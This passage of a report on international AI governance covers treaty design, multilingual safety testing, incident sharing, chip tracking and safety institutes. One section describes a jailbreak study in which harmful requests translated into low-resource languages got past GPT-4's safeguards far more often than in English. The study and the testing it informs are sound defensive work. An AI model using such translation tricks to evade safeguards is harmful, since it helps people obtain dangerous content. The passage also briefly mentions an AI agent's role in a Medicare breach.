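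Scher and colleagues defend the small Council, arguing that it reflects who has power over AI and can change the rules quickly. They expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every other country. But they acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea acquired them after signing it.

They admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The treaty could also fail if better training methods made it possible to train dangerous models within its limits. Its restrictions on research are meant to slow such progress, but inspecting the work of a few mathematicians is much harder than inspecting a data centre.

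### Small clubs and universal membership

An agreement between the two states with frontier AI would be easier to reach than one among all 193 UN members, and it would cover most of the danger for now. The political scientist David Victor argued similarly in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011) that UN climate talks suffered from trying to include everyone, and that a few large emitters should begin among themselves. Frontier AI is much more concentrated than emissions. A small group can also share secret test results that its members would not show to every government.

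A small group still has to deal with countries that benefit without joining. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that members charge a minimum price for carbon and put a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, large groups did not hold together without the tariff. A low tariff was enough to keep most countries in when the carbon price was $25 a tonne, but keeping them in was much harder at $100. By the same logic, countries would need a stronger reason to join an AI treaty that demanded more of them.

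Under the halt treaty, members would deny chips to non-members instead of taxing their goods. This would be a serious penalty for India, which plans very large data centres, but a small one for Malawi, which buys few AI chips. Under the draft, Malawians could still rent monitored computing power abroad. A club of middle powers could impose a comparable penalty on the United States only by withholding chip-making machines and components, which would also badly hurt its own members.

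If every state joined a treaty, developers could not avoid its rules by moving to another country, and every state would have a say in the rules that bind it. But if decisions require consensus, one government can block all the others. A treaty can avoid this by being open to every state without giving each one a veto.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the best precedent for starting small and admitting others later. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it on the first day, in September 1987, and every UN member eventually joined. India and China joined only after the 1990 meeting in London, where members promised developing countries money and gave them equal weight in votes on the timetable for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. Later members could therefore help change the treaty.

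A comparable AI treaty could begin with the United States, China and the main chip suppliers, then let any state join on published terms, with a vote on later changes. WAICO is open to every state and gives its members votes, but the United States is not a member. The halt treaty would include both frontier powers but gives other members no vote. Combining the two would improve on either, though China and the United States might refuse to let others outvote them on their own laboratories. The two countries could keep a veto over limits on frontier AI while all members voted on budgets, deadlines and incident reporting.

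The founders might also promise to grant votes later and then never do it. India and South Korea could refuse to join until they had votes, because the treaty would not last long without those two countries. Malawi could not make that threat, so the original treaty text would have to give it a vote. None of this can start while the American government opposes global rules, but other states can already do some of the work the treaty would need.

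### Testing models in local languages

Developers test their models most thoroughly in English. According to UNIN, the Scientific Panel's brief of November 2026 reports that models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get round the safeguards more easily in some languages with little training data. It also says that tests written with native speakers let countries assess how systems perform in their own languages, and gives examples of locally developed language resources.

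In an older experiment, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach gave 520 harmful requests to GPT-4, then a leading model, in English and in translations made with Google Translate. In English, fewer than 1% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, 79% got one in at least one of the four languages. The combined figure matters because a criminal can try several languages and needs only one to work. Developers have improved their safeguards since, so current models may do much better.

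Testing of this kind is cheap. If a Kenyan team wrote 1,000 requests in Dholuo and two speakers each spent five minutes on every answer, the review would take about 167 hours and cost roughly $1,700 per model at $10 an hour. Writing good requests and training the speakers would add to the cost. The team should send the most dangerous results privately to the developer, because publishing them would show criminals what to ask. The developer can then fix any model that runs on its own servers.

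Singapore is already doing this work with other countries. In 2025 its AI safety institute led a joint exercise in which several governments' institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, which is widely spoken in Kenya. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. The testers also found that when another AI model graded the answers, people still had to check the results.

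### Sharing incident reports

Aviation shows how much a country can contribute without building the technology itself. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation, because international rules give that role to the country where a crash happens. The United States took part as the country that made the aircraft, and French specialists read the flight recorders. China, Ethiopia and many other countries grounded the 737 MAX before the American regulator did.

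There is no such rule for AI. After the Medicare breach, Australian officials had to wait for OpenAI to explain what its agent had done. An AI agreement could give the affected country a right to the agent's records and require the developer's government to help obtain them. Under such an agreement, Australia could have examined the evidence itself.

The OECD already tracks AI incidents through news coverage, and EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European authorities. G7 leaders discussed incident sharing at their June 2026 summit in France, where Kenya and India were among the invited partners. Kenya and Singapore both have national teams that handle cyberattacks, so they could start exchanging reports about AI agents with few extra staff. Governments will report less if they fear embarrassment or a lawsuit, so a shared system would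 need to keep some details confidential.

### Inspecting data centres and tracking chips

No international body inspects data centres to see what models people train there. The closest existing work is on tracking chips. According to Brookings, Pax Silica plans a pilot with Panama's ports and customs service to record the origin of chip and mineral shipments. The pilot is mainly meant to speed up trade, but its records could also help inspectors find missing chips.

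In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the final destination of servers that may have contained advanced Nvidia chips. Singapore can bring such cases because it has capable courts and customs officers, and much trade passes through its port. Kenya has few large data centres to inspect, but it could require operators to register any site above a certain size before they build it. That would be easier than searching for the chips afterwards.

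### Joining the network of safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members run joint exercises, so a small institute can learn from larger ones. China was not a founding member, which limits how useful the network could be for a global agreement.

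For Kenya, membership mainly takes the time of a few specialists, who are hard to replace if a company hires them away. Membership does not oblige any developer to let Kenyan testers examine a model before release. To test a model held on a company's own servers, they need the developer's permission or the help of a larger institute that already has access. Open-weight models are easier to test, because the Kenyans can download them and run them on their own or rented machines. Malawi could reuse the methods that members publish, or send someone to work with the Kenyan team, without first building its own institute.
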